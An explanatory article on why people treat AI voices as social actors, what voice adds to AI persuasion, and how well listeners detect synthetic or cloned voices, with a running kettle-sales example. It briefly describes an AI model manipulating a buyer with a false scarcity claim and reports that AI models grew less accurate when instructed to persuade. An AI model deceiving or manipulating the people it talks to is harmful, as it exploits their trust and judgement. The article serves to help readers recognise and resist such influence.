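# Recognising and resisting the influence of human-like AI voices

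## Why people respond to a talking machine as if it were a person

A voice AI is an AI system that listens to speech and replies in speech. The kind most people know is the voice assistant, such as Amazon's Alexa, Apple's Siri or the voice mode of a chatbot like ChatGPT, which they use for tasks and questions. Other kinds include companion systems, which people talk to for company, and AI callers, which make or answer phone calls on someone's behalf. People tend to apply the manners and expectations of human conversation to these systems, even when they know that no person is there. Psychologists and communication researchers have studied this tendency since the early 1990s and have two main theories of why it happens. One famous result was not found again when a later researcher repeated the experiment.

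### How a voice AI produces its answer

When someone asks a voice assistant of the older design which kettle to buy, the request passes through a chain of separate programs. Speech recognition turns the sound into text, a language model (the kind of program behind text chatbots) writes a reply, and speech synthesis reads the reply aloud. Earlier assistants used a simpler program in place of the language model. *Usability Testing of Spoken Conversational Systems* describes some systems that respond directly to the recognised text and others that first process it to extract what the user wants. Either way, the chain loses anything in the voice that the text doesn't record. If the person sounds weary or laughs halfway through the question, the middle program still receives the same words, and the synthesiser has only the text of the reply to guide its tone.

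Newer models take in audio and produce audio directly. Because one model does both, it can fit its pitch and pace to the exchange, pause, laugh, or stop when the person interrupts. ChatGPT switched to this design in 2024 with GPT-4o. OpenAI reported that its earlier chain of models, which converted speech to text and back, took 2.8 or 5.4 seconds on average to reply, depending on the language model used, and that GPT-4o took about a third of a second, which is close to human timing in conversation. Google and Amazon have since released similar models. Both designs are in use, and a business that runs an AI caller has some reason to keep the chain, since the text it produces is easy to log and check.

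Speech also arrives one word at a time under either design, so the system sets the order and pace in which a listener hears about four kettles. On a page, a reader can skim all four and go back to the second.

### Social rules without the belief

In 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, published ELIZA, a text program that imitated a psychotherapist largely by turning people's typed statements into questions. Some users, including people who knew it was a simple program, confided in it and credited it with understanding. This tendency is called the ELIZA effect.

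Clifford Nass and Byron Reeves, communication researchers at Stanford, turned this kind of anecdote into a research programme. Their claim that "computers are social actors" means that people automatically apply social rules to computers even though they know computers are machines. In *Machines and Mindlessness*, Nass and Moon (2000) call the process mindless because a familiar cue triggers a familiar routine without the person considering whether it fits. Nass told the Stanford University News Service that people rarely say they think a computer is human. His question was "how pathetic can the machine be" and still be treated as one.

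The best-known experiment concerns politeness. Reeves and Nass (1996) give the example of a writer who rings to ask how you liked their book. You will probably say it was fine, but you may be franker if somebody else rings. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are people polite to computers?*, tested whether people show a computer the same courtesy. Thirty Stanford students each worked with a text-based computer tutor, which showed them 20 facts about American culture, gave them a 12-question test and then scored it. The session was scripted, so every student saw the same facts and was told they had got the same eight questions right. As it went through the answers, the computer also praised its own tutoring. Ten students then rated the tutor on the computer they had just used, ten on an identical computer in another room, and ten on paper.

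Students who answered on the same computer gave it an average score of 5.6, compared with 4.5 from those who answered on the other one. Which computer asked the questions accounted for about a third of the variation in the ratings. The same-computer ratings also varied less from person to person, which the researchers took as a sign of white lies. The researchers had deliberately kept the machine unlike a person, giving it no face or sound and having its text use "this computer" and never "I". Politeness towards the programmer should have raised both scores, since the programmer was equally responsible for both computers. A second study, with thirty people and computers that used a voice, gave the same result.

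In another experiment in the series, a computer tutored people in a recorded voice, and then either the same voice or a different one evaluated the tutoring. People disliked and distrusted the computer more when the same voice praised the tutoring, as they would a person who boasted. *Anthropomorphism, Agency, & Ethopoeia* (1993) reports that people treated different voices as distinct agents, and that computer-literate people needed only minimal social cues to apply such rules. If a second voice in the kitchen agrees with the first about the kettle, the listener may therefore treat it as a second opinion, although one company could be running both.

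Participants responded socially to computers while denying that they did. *The User-In-Context Framework* (2026) recounts that the effects appeared even in people who explicitly rejected the idea that computers deserve social treatment. Asking oneself "am I treating this thing as a person?" is therefore a poor test. An AI notice, which tells the listener that the voice is a machine, is also of limited use, because everyone in these experiments already knew they were dealing with a machine.

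### The failed replication

In 2022, Evelien Heyselaar of Radboud University in the Netherlands repeated the text version of the politeness experiment. The study, published as *The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023), used the original scripts and questionnaire but left out the paper group. It tested 132 people, compared with 20 in the original comparison. Both groups rated the tutor 5.7 on average, and the original difference in how much their ratings varied had also disappeared.

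Researchers often express such results as an effect size, d, which is the difference between two averages divided by the spread of the scores. They usually call 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. Heyselaar's d was −0.03. The original figures give a d of about 1.6, which is very large for a study of politeness and should perhaps have made people more wary of a comparison between two groups of ten. The new sample is too small to exclude a slight politeness effect, with a d of up to about 0.3, but the data rule out one as large as the original.

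This result seriously weakens the strong form of the theory, which explicitly predicted that time and experience would not matter. Reeves and Nass had argued that for nearly all of human history only living creatures, and mostly humans, produced rich social behaviour, so brains evolved to respond to it quickly and without checking the source. In their phrase, "it is belief, not disbelief, that is automatic". Thirty years is too short to change an evolved reflex, yet the response had disappeared.

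Heyselaar's explanation is novelty. The Stanford students used computers every day, but mostly for word processing and email, so a computer that commented on its own performance was new and strange to them. By 2022, people were used to such computers. Heyselaar sorts earlier studies by novelty too: people responded socially to a talking car navigation system in 2005, to Alexa, and to a lost robot that needed help in 2016, but not to a text chatbot in 2003 or to robots in 2021. This sorting looks a little convenient, since it is hard to see why a chatbot was already familiar in 2003 if a robot was still a novelty in 2016. Studies that follow the same people over time support the explanation better. Children learned more from a robot tutor at first, but the advantage had shrunk after three weeks. People who talked with a text chatbot for three weeks rated it lower on intimacy, believability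 and likeability with each conversation.

Heyselaar also raises a more mundane explanation, that people today assume computers share data over a network. Participants who went next door to fill in the questionnaire may have thought the first computer would have access to their answers anyway, and so may have been polite there too. The scores fit this rather well, since 5.7 is close to the polite group's score in the original study and well above the frank group's. But Dutch students in 2022 may have liked the tutor more than Californians did thirty years earlier, and the design cannot distinguish between these explanations.

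It is uncertain how much of this applies to voice AI. Heyselaar tested a silent desktop computer, so that result doesn't refute the study with voice computers, though that study had only thirty participants. *Linguistic perspective-taking in verbal communication with LLMs* cites the failed replication but still predicts social responses to chatbots, because chatbots are new and give off stronger social cues than a desktop computer. If novelty matters, voice AI also keeps renewing it. People who had grown used to Alexa's even, scripted replies were met a few years later with voices that laughed and could be interrupted. People who get used to a machine also may not treat it as a tool. *The impact of college students' social anxiety on human-machine trust* describes a revised version of the theory, in which people gradually develop routines specific to machines and follow them as mindlessly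 as they once followed the human ones. On that view, regular users of voice assistants would stop being polite to them but might still accept their suggestions out of habit.

The safest reading is that people do respond socially to machines in some settings, but that these responses are not necessarily universal or permanent. This is more encouraging than the original theory for anyone who hopes to resist them, because a response that weakens with experience might also weaken with training.

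### Three reasons to see a person, and why speech supplies all of them

Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo (2007), in *On seeing human*, propose a theory of when people anthropomorphise, which means attributing human traits, feelings or intentions to something that is not human. They name three things that make anthropomorphism more likely.

One reason is that knowledge about humans comes readily to mind and seems to apply. When people meet something whose inner workings they cannot see, they start from what they know about themselves and other people. A voice brings this knowledge to mind very easily. Nass pointed out that babies can tell their mother's voice within a week of birth, and adults need only a few seconds of speech to form an impression of the speaker's sex, age and mood. Festerling and Siraj (2021), in *Anthropomorphizing Technology*, cite the claim by Nass and his co-author Scott Brave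 that evolution has made humans "voice-activated", with brains that equate voices with people. Schroeder and Epley (2016), in *Mistaking Minds and Machines*, found that people were more likely to credit a script to a human author when they heard it than when they read it.

The second is the wish to understand and predict what is going on, which psychologists call effectance motivation. A conversation prompts this wish far more than a kettle does, because each turn depends on a guess about what the other party meant and what will come next. Few users could say how a speech model arrives at its next sentence, but anyone can work with "she's checking the prices" or "it didn't like that question". Imagining a speaker with intentions is an easy way to predict what the machine will do, and often a fairly good one.

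The third is the wish for company. Lonely people are more inclined to see human traits in gadgets, such as free will in an alarm clock that rolls away from the sleeper. *Reminders of Social Connection Can Attenuate Anthropomorphism* reports that a direct replication with 178 people found this link again, and that reminding people of a close, supportive relationship made them anthropomorphise less. The second finding matters more here because it suggests that the need for company can rise and fall in the same person. Neither finding is about voices, so it is an inference, though a small one, that something which answers aloud when spoken to appeals to that need more strongly than an alarm clock does.

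Reeves and Nass disagree with Epley about whether anthropomorphism is automatic, which matters for resistance. They distinguished automatic social responses from anthropomorphism, which they regarded as a conscious belief that takes effort and fades when people are tired or distracted. Epley thinks anthropomorphism is at least partly automatic. Chicago Booth's *Are you looking at me* summarises his view that people can see the world only through a human lens, and that a feature such as eyes or a voice can be enough to trigger the idea of a human. In an interview with Behavioral Scientist, Epley said that people know Siri is mindless machinery and at the same time find it intelligent.

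Phillips and de Visser (2026), in *Humanlikeness as design, anthropomorphism as inference*, distinguish humanlikeness, which designers build into a machine, from anthropomorphism, an inference that observers draw and revise as they watch the machine behave. They write about robots, and give the example of one that backs away as a person approaches. One observer thinks it is frightened, while another thinks it is being polite. A voice assistant that pauses before naming a kettle is similarly open to interpretation. It might seem to be weighing the options, but the pause could equally be caused by a slow connection or be an effect that a designer wanted. Listeners have some control over what they conclude from it. Phillips and de Visser expect people who understand such mechanisms to read less into them as exposure grows, though not everyone to the same degree.

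### What influence means when the subject is a kettle

Suppose the assistant in the kitchen now recommends a £45 kettle and says that it boils a litre in under three minutes and switches itself off. If this is true and the person can ask for another, the recommendation is persuasion, which changes what someone believes or does through communication that leaves them free to refuse. If the assistant also says that only two are left when the warehouse holds thousands, that is manipulation, which influences people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement.

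A voice that sounds hurt when a person hesitates is a harder case. The tone can sway the person, but it makes no claim that anyone could check, and a human shop assistant might sound disappointed without anybody calling it manipulation. In one study reviewed by Festerling and Siraj, a voice assistant that answered insults with humanlike empathy could make people feel guilty. When the pressure comes from tone alone, it lies in the prosody (the pitch, pace, loudness and rhythm of speech). *Do AI Voices Learn Social Nuances?* (2025) calls prosody a central channel for implicit social signals and studies one of them, slowing down to be polite.

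The person may also feel that someone else is in the kitchen. This feeling of being with someone during an exchange is called social presence. *High- versus low-anthropomorphic-cue packages and health-information trust* distinguishes it from the theory of Nass and his colleagues, which seeks to explain why cues such as a voice draw a social response at all. Social presence is the feeling that results, and it includes closeness, warmth and a sense that the other party is there and responsive. It can persist after an AI notice because the notice leaves the cues in place, though it may change how people interpret them.

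Reliance, or acting on what a system says, depends partly on trust, the belief that the system will serve one well. The two often go together, but someone in a hurry may buy the kettle an assistant recommends while thinking it is probably pushing whatever earns its owner the most, and someone else may trust the assistant and still read reviews. A study that measures only how trustworthy a voice sounds therefore doesn't show whether people act on what it says. Seeming human matters for both trust and reliance. *The mind in the machine* treats anthropomorphism as an important determinant of trust in machines, and *Social Cognition Unbound* connects seeing something as humanlike with whether it can exert social influence.

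People can resist this influence by using persuasion knowledge, the awareness that a message is meant to influence them and of how it tries to. The term comes from *The Persuasion Knowledge Model*, a 1994 paper by the consumer researchers Marian Friestad and Peter Wright, who had human salespeople and advertisers in mind. In their model, the target of a persuasion attempt draws on knowledge of the topic (kettles), the agent (who is recommending this one and what they stand to gain) and persuasion itself (what salespeople do and how one can respond). People add to this knowledge all their lives, and when they recognise something as a tactic, they interpret it differently. "Great choice, that one's my favourite" seems like a friendly remark until the listener reflects that a retailer runs the assistant, which has never used a kettle.

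Shoppers have had decades to learn how salespeople persuade them, but far less time to learn how voice AI does, so some researchers now try to teach persuasion literacy, the ability to recognise and deal with a system's attempts at persuasion. What listeners know about the agent is likely to be the weakest of their three stores of knowledge. After a year of hearing the voice in the kitchen each morning, they may have a clear impression of somebody patient and rather funny, but not know who gets paid when they buy a kettle through it.

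## How much a voice adds to what the machine says

When an AI voice tells someone that a £45 kettle boils a litre in under three minutes, the words probably have whatever effect they would have in print. The voice adds only the difference between hearing the sentence and reading it. People who talk to a machine can't easily notice that difference, because the words and the voice reach them together. Researchers can measure it by giving one group an answer to read and another group the same answer to hear. Few researchers have done this with AI systems. Their results conflict, and most of the differences they found are small.

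Gaiser and Utz (2024), in *Is Hearing Really Believing?*, examine how much the channel affects the credibility of what people learn from smart speakers, which are loudspeakers with a built-in voice assistant. Everyday experience is a poor guide to this because spoken and written answers often differ in more than the channel. A smart speaker often gives an answer without saying where it came from, while a page of search results shows a source beside each one. Someone who believes the speaker more readily than the page may be responding to the voice, or may just not have seen a dubious web address that would have put them off. A fair comparison has to keep the words and the source the same.

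### The same answers with and without a voice

Cohn and colleagues (2024), in *Believing Anthropomorphism*, came close to this with 2,165 American adults. Each person clicked a button marked "Ask" to put twenty fixed questions to what looked like a chatbot. The questions covered health, medications, careers, travel and cooking, and ranged from the symptoms of a stroke to how much salt is in a dash. Everyone saw the same answers as text, and half also heard a synthetic female voice read them aloud. The researchers also varied whether answers began with "Here's what I found" or "Here's what the system found".

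The voice made the system seem slightly more human. People rated the system on five scales, such as machine-like to human-like and artificial to lifelike. The published statistics imply an effect size (d) of about 0.17, just short of a small effect. Whether the system called itself "I" made no difference to these ratings.

After each answer, people also rated how accurate it was, from "not at all" to "completely". Those who heard the voice gave higher ratings. The paper reports this difference as a coefficient in a statistical model. Converted to percentages, it means that a typical participant would have rated about 33% of the answers completely accurate without the voice and about 38% with it. That is roughly one more answer in every twenty, and corresponds to a d of about 0.1.

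Even this small effect is less certain than it looks. The paper's standard error for it, a measure of uncertainty, is seven to ten times smaller than those for two other ratings that the same people gave after the same answers, probably because it was miscalculated. With a standard error like the other two, the effect would still be distinguishable from zero, but much less clearly.

The voice slightly increased trust in the information but had no detectable effect on the other measures. People who heard it did not rate the system as more trustworthy overall, thought it just as risky to rely on a wrong answer, and were as likely to say they would check the answer elsewhere. If that holds outside the experiment, the harm is limited, because a person who finds an answer slightly more convincing and still checks it loses very little. However, participants were only saying what they would do about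 questions someone else had chosen, and none of them had to check anything.

People who saw the system as more human rated it as more trustworthy, but this does not show that a voice builds trust by making a machine seem human. The voice raised the human-likeness scores without raising the trustworthiness scores. Also, one of the five human-likeness scales ran from incompetent to competent, which is already close to a judgement about trust.

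The word "I" had narrower effects. It made answers about medications seem more accurate and less risky to rely on, but made answers about careers seem less accurate and riskier. Cohn and colleagues speculate that "I" sounds like an expert when the subject is a drug and like someone with an opinion when the subject is a career change. They also think people may have stopped noticing a phrase that opened every answer, whereas the voice continued throughout.

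Earlier experiments found that voices had a stronger effect on trust. In *The mind in the machine*, people trusted a self-driving car more when it had a recorded human voice, but that version also had a name, Iris, so the increase can't be attributed to the voice alone. Cohn and colleagues also cite a 2005 study by Qiu and Benbasat in which a synthetic voice raised trust in an on-screen character. People in 2005 had heard far fewer talking machines, so novelty could have inflated these results, just as it may explain the failed politeness replication.

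### A voice that made the machine seem less human

In *Is voice really persuasive?* (2022), Ischen, Araujo and colleagues registered a prediction, before collecting data, that a voice would make an assistant seem more human. They asked 450 Dutch adults to get a dinner recipe from an assistant. It offered three pasta dishes and then listed eleven ingredients for the one the person chose, naming a brand for five of them, so the recipe was also an advertisement. People either typed and read, spoke and listened, or spoke and listened with a written record of the conversation on the screen.

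Contrary to the prediction, people who typed to the assistant rated it as more human-like than people who spoke to it. On a scale from 1 to 7, the average rating was 4.20 among those who typed, 3.84 among those who spoke and could also see the conversation, and 3.59 among those who spoke and could not see it. The difference between text and voice alone has an effect size (d) of about 0.4, more than twice the size of the effect that Cohn and colleagues found in the opposite direction.

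The most likely reason is the voice itself. It was Xander, a synthetic young man's voice that came with the Chrome browser in 2020. Ischen and colleagues point out that text gives readers few clues about who wrote it, so they can imagine a person. A slightly robotic voice prevents this, because each sentence reminds the listener that a machine is speaking.

They also expected a voice to take up more of people's attention, making them less able to notice that the assistant was selling something. People did report slightly more mental effort when they spoke, at about 3.4 or 3.5 out of 7 compared with 3.1 for typing, although the differences between individual groups were too small to be reliable. But those who reported more effort were more aware of the selling. This doesn't prove that effort makes people vigilant, because the experiment did not control how hard anyone tried. Someone who listened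 closely would have both noticed the brands and reported more effort. Through its effects on effort and awareness, the voice changed people's opinions of the brands by only about a hundredth of a point on a seven-point scale.

The voice made little difference to the advertising's effect. *Persuasive agents*, a doctoral thesis that includes this experiment (Ischen, 2022), concludes that people liked the brands equally after speaking and after typing, and were equally willing to buy them. They also recognised the intention to sell to the same extent. The only clear difference was that people who typed remembered more of the branded content. Someone who hears about four kettles may therefore struggle to remember which one had the good warranty.

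Exclusions and differences between the groups weaken all the experiment's comparisons. The researchers excluded over 700 people, more than they kept, mostly for failing attention checks or barely using the assistant. The remaining participants included 203 people who typed and 113 who used voice alone. Those who typed were more familiar with virtual assistants, by a full point out of 7. The researchers adjusted for this statistically, but they could only adjust for differences they had measured. The result is good evidence that a voice doesn't automatically make a machine seem human, but weaker evidence that text makes it seem more human than voice does.

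### Why the results differ

Both experiments compared voice with text, but in different ways. In the American study, everyone could read the answers and the voice was an extra. In the Dutch one, people had to speak as well as listen, and some had nothing to read. The Dutch groups who spoke reported similar effort whether or not they could see the conversation, so Ischen and colleagues suspected that the strain came from talking to the machine rather than listening to it. Someone who has to repeat "chicken" to a browser is unlikely to feel strongly that they are talking with a person. People in the American study avoided that effort because they only had to click a button marked "Ask".

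A visible transcript lets listeners go back over what was said, so a voice with a transcript may have less influence than a voice alone. It may also have more, if the text fills in words the listener missed. The American study can't settle this because it had no group that only listened. In the Dutch study, the assistant seemed slightly more human with a transcript than without one, but the difference was too small to draw a conclusion from.

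Voice quality probably explains more of the disagreement than either of these. The American study used a newer and smoother synthetic voice than Xander, the one in the Dutch study, and it raised human-likeness a little. Neither study used a model that produces speech directly and can laugh or hesitate, so both may understate the effect of 2026 voices. Cohn and colleagues add that people judge a synthetic voice more harshly when they can compare it with a better one, so Xander might have seemed human to someone who had heard only worse voices.

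Both experiments also lasted a single session. Klein and Utz (2026), in *Tool or Social Actor?*, ran four rounds of surveys with people who already used conversational AI, starting with 618 people and ending with 485. They asked whether people saw the AI as a tool or a social actor, whether they mainly typed or talked to it, and how credible they found it. In each round, people who saw it more as a social actor also enjoyed it more and thought it more intelligent, and people with these impressions tended to find it more credible. Whether they typed or talked made no such difference.

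This fits the idea that what people believe about a machine matters more than whether its words are spoken or written. But this was a survey, so nobody was assigned to voice or text. People who choose to talk to an AI may differ from those who type, and they may use it for different things, such as setting timers instead of asking about a medicine. These differences could hide an effect of voice or be mistaken for one.

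The link between seeing an AI as a social actor and finding it credible also has a limit. Klein and Utz used a statistical model that separates lasting differences between people from changes within one person. They found no sign that a shift in someone's view of the AI changed their enjoyment or their impression of its intelligence and, through that, how credible they found it. Perhaps some people are warmer towards these systems in every respect. If so, persuading them to think of the assistant as a tool might not make them more sceptical of what it tells them.

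### Testing persuasion through a voice

People can find an answer credible without it changing their minds. To tell whether a conversation changed someone's opinion, researchers have to measure that opinion before and after. Two studies did this with spoken AI, but neither compared voice with text in a way that isolates the voice's effect.

In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) had people rate from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with a claim, for example that social media makes people stupid. The language model GPT-5 then argued for the opposite side over four exchanges, and people rated their agreement again after each of its messages. In the spoken version, 24 people could talk to the system and heard its replies in a synthetic voice, with a transcript on the screen. The instructions limited each reply to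 300 characters (around fifty words) or about 30 seconds, whichever was shorter.

The spoken arguments moved opinions more than a control conversation about an unrelated topic did, and so did typed arguments in a separate group of 32. This shows that an AI can persuade people by voice, but not whether the voice helped. The control group had only nine people, and Moore and colleagues did not test speech directly against text. With groups of 24 and 32, such a test would reliably detect only a difference with a d of about 0.75 or more, several times larger than anything Cohn and colleagues found. Moore and colleagues also collected data from some groups at different times, and they advise caution in comparing them.

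OpenAI ran a much larger test in 2024, before it released GPT-4o's voice. The *GPT-4o System Card*, the model's safety report, describes a study of more than 3,800 people in American states where the Senate race was not close. Some listened to a recorded political message from the AI or a person, and others had a spoken conversation with one or the other. OpenAI measured which party they preferred in a hypothetical election.

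The AI was less persuasive than people in both recordings and conversations. Its recordings shifted opinion by 6.1%, compared with 7.8% for recordings by people. Its conversations shifted opinion by 5.7%, compared with 8.9% for conversations with a person. A week later, the effect of the AI conversations had shrunk to 0.8%, and the effect of its recordings had fallen slightly below zero.

OpenAI classed the model's voice as a low risk for persuasion and its text as just reaching medium risk. The two tests had different designs, so these ratings don't show whether the model persuaded people less by voice than by text. The text test covered views on topics such as abortion and immigration and compared the AI's articles and chatbots with articles by professional writers. The AI did no better than the writers overall, though it beat them in three of twelve comparisons. The voice study had no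 group that read the spoken messages, so it couldn't show what the voice added.

The test is mainly of historical interest, since the model is several generations old and its maker ran the test on its own product. Conversation worked better than a recording for the human speakers but not for the AI. Either the early voice model was bad at using what people said back to it, or the difference was due to chance. Text chatbots have not shown this weakness since.

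### Why typed AI conversations persuade

The largest persuasion experiments have all used text, so they measure how persuasive the words are without a voice. The words account for the larger part of the influence a listener has to correct for.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), 76,977 British adults each had a typed conversation with one of 19 language models that tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. A conversation changed people's views more than a 200-word message by the same model, by 41% with GPT-4o and 52% with GPT-4.5. Being able to reply evidently made people easier to persuade, even without a voice.

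The researchers also instructed the models to use different approaches, such as telling stories, appealing to the person's moral values, or asking questions and listening. Models told to supply facts and evidence were the most persuasive, shifting opinion by 10.6 points out of 100. Models told only to be as persuasive as possible shifted it by 8.3 points, and both moral appeals and sympathetic questioning did worse than that. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point on average.

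The number of checkable claims in a conversation accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasion between the experiment's conditions, and for 75% among models that AI companies had trained themselves. Accuracy often fell. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use information, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. Telling one model to make up its information did not make it more persuasive.

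A year later, the same lead researcher and a partly different team tested AI against skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026). They recruited members of the public, the winners of a persuasion tournament, elite competitive debaters and professional fundraisers. Participants typed with one of these people or with an AI, without being told which. The AI was more persuasive than every group, by 8.2 points over ordinary members of the public and 4.6 over the debaters, who included four world champions and had about eight hours of paid preparation. In a separate test, people could give some of a £1 bonus to charity. The AI raised the average gift by 21p, and the fundraisers by 7p.

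The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool, which let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This did not reliably improve them, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The researchers also limited the AI to human length and speed. Debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write replies of 54 words, while the AI had produced 294 words almost at once. With these limits, the AI tied with the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points and a margin of error of less than two points either way.

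The limits cut the number of checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. They also made the AI less persuasive, even though it seemed more human by 7.5 points out of 100. This is evidence against the assumption that the most human-like machine is the most dangerous. People mainly missed strong arguments and things to learn in the slower version, and rated it about 12 points lower on both.

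The experiment changed length and delay together, so it can't show which one mattered. The link between the number of claims and persuasion is also a correlation, although it held for both human and AI persuaders. Each claim might add a little, or making more claims might raise the chance that one of them convinces a particular person. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case. That would be the most worrying explanation, because participants were very poor at noticing false claims. The share of a persuader's claims that were wrong had almost no relation to whether people felt their partner had made things up.

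When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had dropped from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

### What may change at speaking speed

Nobody in these experiments heard a voice, so any conclusion about speech is an inference. Speech should take away some of the AI's advantage because it is slow. English speakers usually speak at around 150 words a minute. At that rate the AI's average typed reply would take two minutes to say, and few people would listen to a kitchen assistant talk about kettles for that long. A spoken reply of twenty seconds holds about fifty words, close to the length at which the AI only tied with the debaters.

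Speech would also help the human side. A debater who needs 95 seconds to type 54 words could say more than 200 in the same time. Over the phone, the AI would have to slow down, so the gap in word count should narrow further. The AI would still have the considerable advantage of instantly recalling a relevant fact on any subject, but it could no longer deliver five times as many words as the debater.

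A voice AI can still deliver a lot of information. The slowed AI made roughly one checkable claim every thirty words. If an AI caller made claims at that rate and did half the talking, it would make about a dozen in a five-minute call, as many as the slowed AI made in a whole typed conversation. The slowed AI still moved opinions about as much as a coached champion debater did. A voice AI may well be less persuasive per minute than a chatbot but still persuasive enough to deserve caution.

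Speech may also weaken people's defences, which would partly make up for its slowness. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the AI's long, rapid messages may have given readers less opportunity for counterarguing, which means objecting to a message, aloud or in thought. Listeners face a similar problem because they can't set the pace. But the Dutch recipe experiment suggests that people remember less of what they hear, and a claim they forget before the end of the call can't have much lasting effect. The evidence does not show whether the weaker defences or the poorer memory matters more.

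Rapport may be another source of influence, and Hackenburg and colleagues think it could matter more in spoken or face-to-face conversation than in text. But they also cite large recent studies that cast doubt on this. One found that political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text. Another found that skilled, nonjudgmental listening did not make video conversations more persuasive. If a face and a voice together add so little, a voice alone is unlikely to make a weak argument much more persuasive.

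### How large an effect to assume

A plain synthetic voice probably makes a listener only slightly more likely to believe a single factual answer than the same words in text. A reasonable estimate of the effect size is about 0.1, with moderate confidence. This estimate comes mainly from one large experiment in which everyone could also read the answers. When the voice replaces the text, it is unclear whether the effect is positive, since a poor voice can make a machine seem less human.

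Estimates for persuasion are less certain. Typed conversations with capable models have moved political opinions by roughly 8 to 14 points out of 100, but no one has measured well how much a voice would add to or subtract from that. The recipe experiment found no clear difference in how much people liked the brands or wanted to buy them. The best guess is therefore that a voice changes little, but the studies are too few and too small to rule out a moderate effect in either direction. This guess is most likely to be wrong for the newest voices.

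An average can also hide a stronger effect on some people. These figures measure only the effect of having a voice. They don't measure the effect of a tone chosen to sway the listener, whether people reveal more when they talk, or whether they grow attached to a voice over several weeks.

In the kettle example, the recommendation itself probably contains most of what the listener needs to correct. The listener can ask whether the kettle boils a litre in under three minutes, and what the assistant left out about the other three kettles.

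## Finding out whether a voice is a machine and whom it serves

Suppose that this time a friendly woman phones to sell the £45 kettle. She says she is ringing from the shop where the household bought its last one, and that the price goes up tonight. Before considering the kettle itself, the person who answers needs to find out whether she is a machine and who gains if they say yes. Researchers and lawmakers have concentrated on the first question. The second is usually more useful, because any caller, human or AI, could be lying or telling the truth about the kettle.

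### How well people can tell by ear

Measuring how well listeners detect synthetic voices takes two numbers. The hit rate is the share of synthetic voices they recognise as synthetic, and the false-alarm rate is the share of real voices they wrongly call synthetic. Someone who called every voice synthetic would have a perfect hit rate, so the hit rate alone means very little.

The largest test so far was an online game, reported in *Eroding Trust in Real Speech* (Müller and Choong, 2026). Its 1,768 players heard English clips from real people and from 138 speech systems, and made 35,532 judgements. They caught 71% of the fakes but also called 36% of the real voices fake. They caught about three-quarters of the fakes from some kinds of system, but only 61% of those from commercial services, which are widely available.

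Clones, which copy a particular person's voice, are harder to detect than generic synthetic voices. In *Voice clones sound realistic but not (yet) hyperrealistic*, Lavan, Irvine and colleagues (2025) mixed forty real voices with either forty generic ones or clones of the same forty speakers. Listeners called 41% of the generic voices human. They called 58% of the clones human, statistically no different from the 62% for the real voices in the same test. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones*, by Barrington, Cooper and Farid (2025), 300 listeners did somewhat better. In *Human detection of AI-generated faces and voices is not domain-general*, by Ivory, McGettigan and colleagues (2026), 172 young adults who could play each clip just once were right only 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%.

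An AI voice is easier to recognise in a conversation than from a single sentence. Li, Gao and colleagues (*Human or Machine?*, 2026) recorded 28 people talking with nine voice AIs from 2025, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Another 397 people then judged whether the second speaker in a recording was human. They took the AIs for human only 7 to 31% of the time, depending on the system. The AIs kept track of the conversation almost as well as people do, but their rhythm was too regular, they stressed the wrong words, and they rarely said "um" or took an audible breath.

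| Study | Synthetic voices | Hit rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Müller and Choong | 138 speech systems | 71% | 36% |
| Barrington and colleagues | Clones | 61% | 33% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Generic voices | 59% | 19% |
| Lavan and colleagues | Clones | 42% | 38% |
| Ivory and colleagues | Clones, heard once | 51% | 44% |
| Li and colleagues | Voice AIs in conversation | 69–93% | 13% in English, 30% in Chinese |

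The conversation study is the most encouraging for anyone who hopes to recognise a machine by ear. Its findings are also likely to become outdated the soonest, because the systems it tested are more than a year old and the researchers published a detailed list of faults for developers to fix.

Even a fairly good listener's suspicions are unreliable when most callers are human. If ten of the next hundred callers were machines, then at the rates from Müller and Choong an average listener would pick out seven of the ten but would also suspect 32 of the 90 people. Fewer than one in five suspicions would be right. If half the callers were machines, about two in three would be right, which is still a weak basis for hanging up on somebody.

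When a call seems to come from a relative, the listener needs to know whether the caller really is that relative. Barrington and colleagues played pairs of voice clips to 304 people and asked whether the same person was speaking in both. When one clip was real and the other was a clone of the same speaker, the typical participant answered "same person" 83% of the time. They gave that answer 11% of the time when the clips came from two different people with similar voices. The listeners did not know the speakers, and people might do better with a relative's voice. Still, recognising a voice is no longer good evidence of who is speaking.

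### Why listening harder is a weak method

People who practise telling human voices from AI ones tend to become more suspicious but little more accurate. In *Short-Term Perceptual Training Modulates Neural Responses to Deepfake Speech*, Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had thirty Mandarin speakers judge several hundred sentences, listen to twelve minutes of recordings labelled "human" or "AI", and then judge a new set. Their ability to tell the two apart improved so little that the improvement could have been chance, though thirty people is too few to rule out a modest gain. They answered "AI" much more often after the training, but they may have learned to expect machines because two-thirds of the labelled recordings were synthetic.

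Electrodes on the participants' scalps recorded different brain responses to real and synthetic speech only after the training. Yang and colleagues take this as a sign that better training could work. They may be right, but a different brain response is of no use during a phone call if it doesn't change the person's answer.

The players in Müller and Choong's game learned after each clip whether they had been right. They scored 67% in their first five rounds, and those who went past fifteen rounds scored 71%. Improvement stopped after about twenty rounds. Some of this gain may not be learning, since weaker players may have given up sooner. *A survey of AI-generated voices and their detection* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider literature that short training in what to listen for makes people less unsure and somewhat more accurate, but they still make many mistakes.

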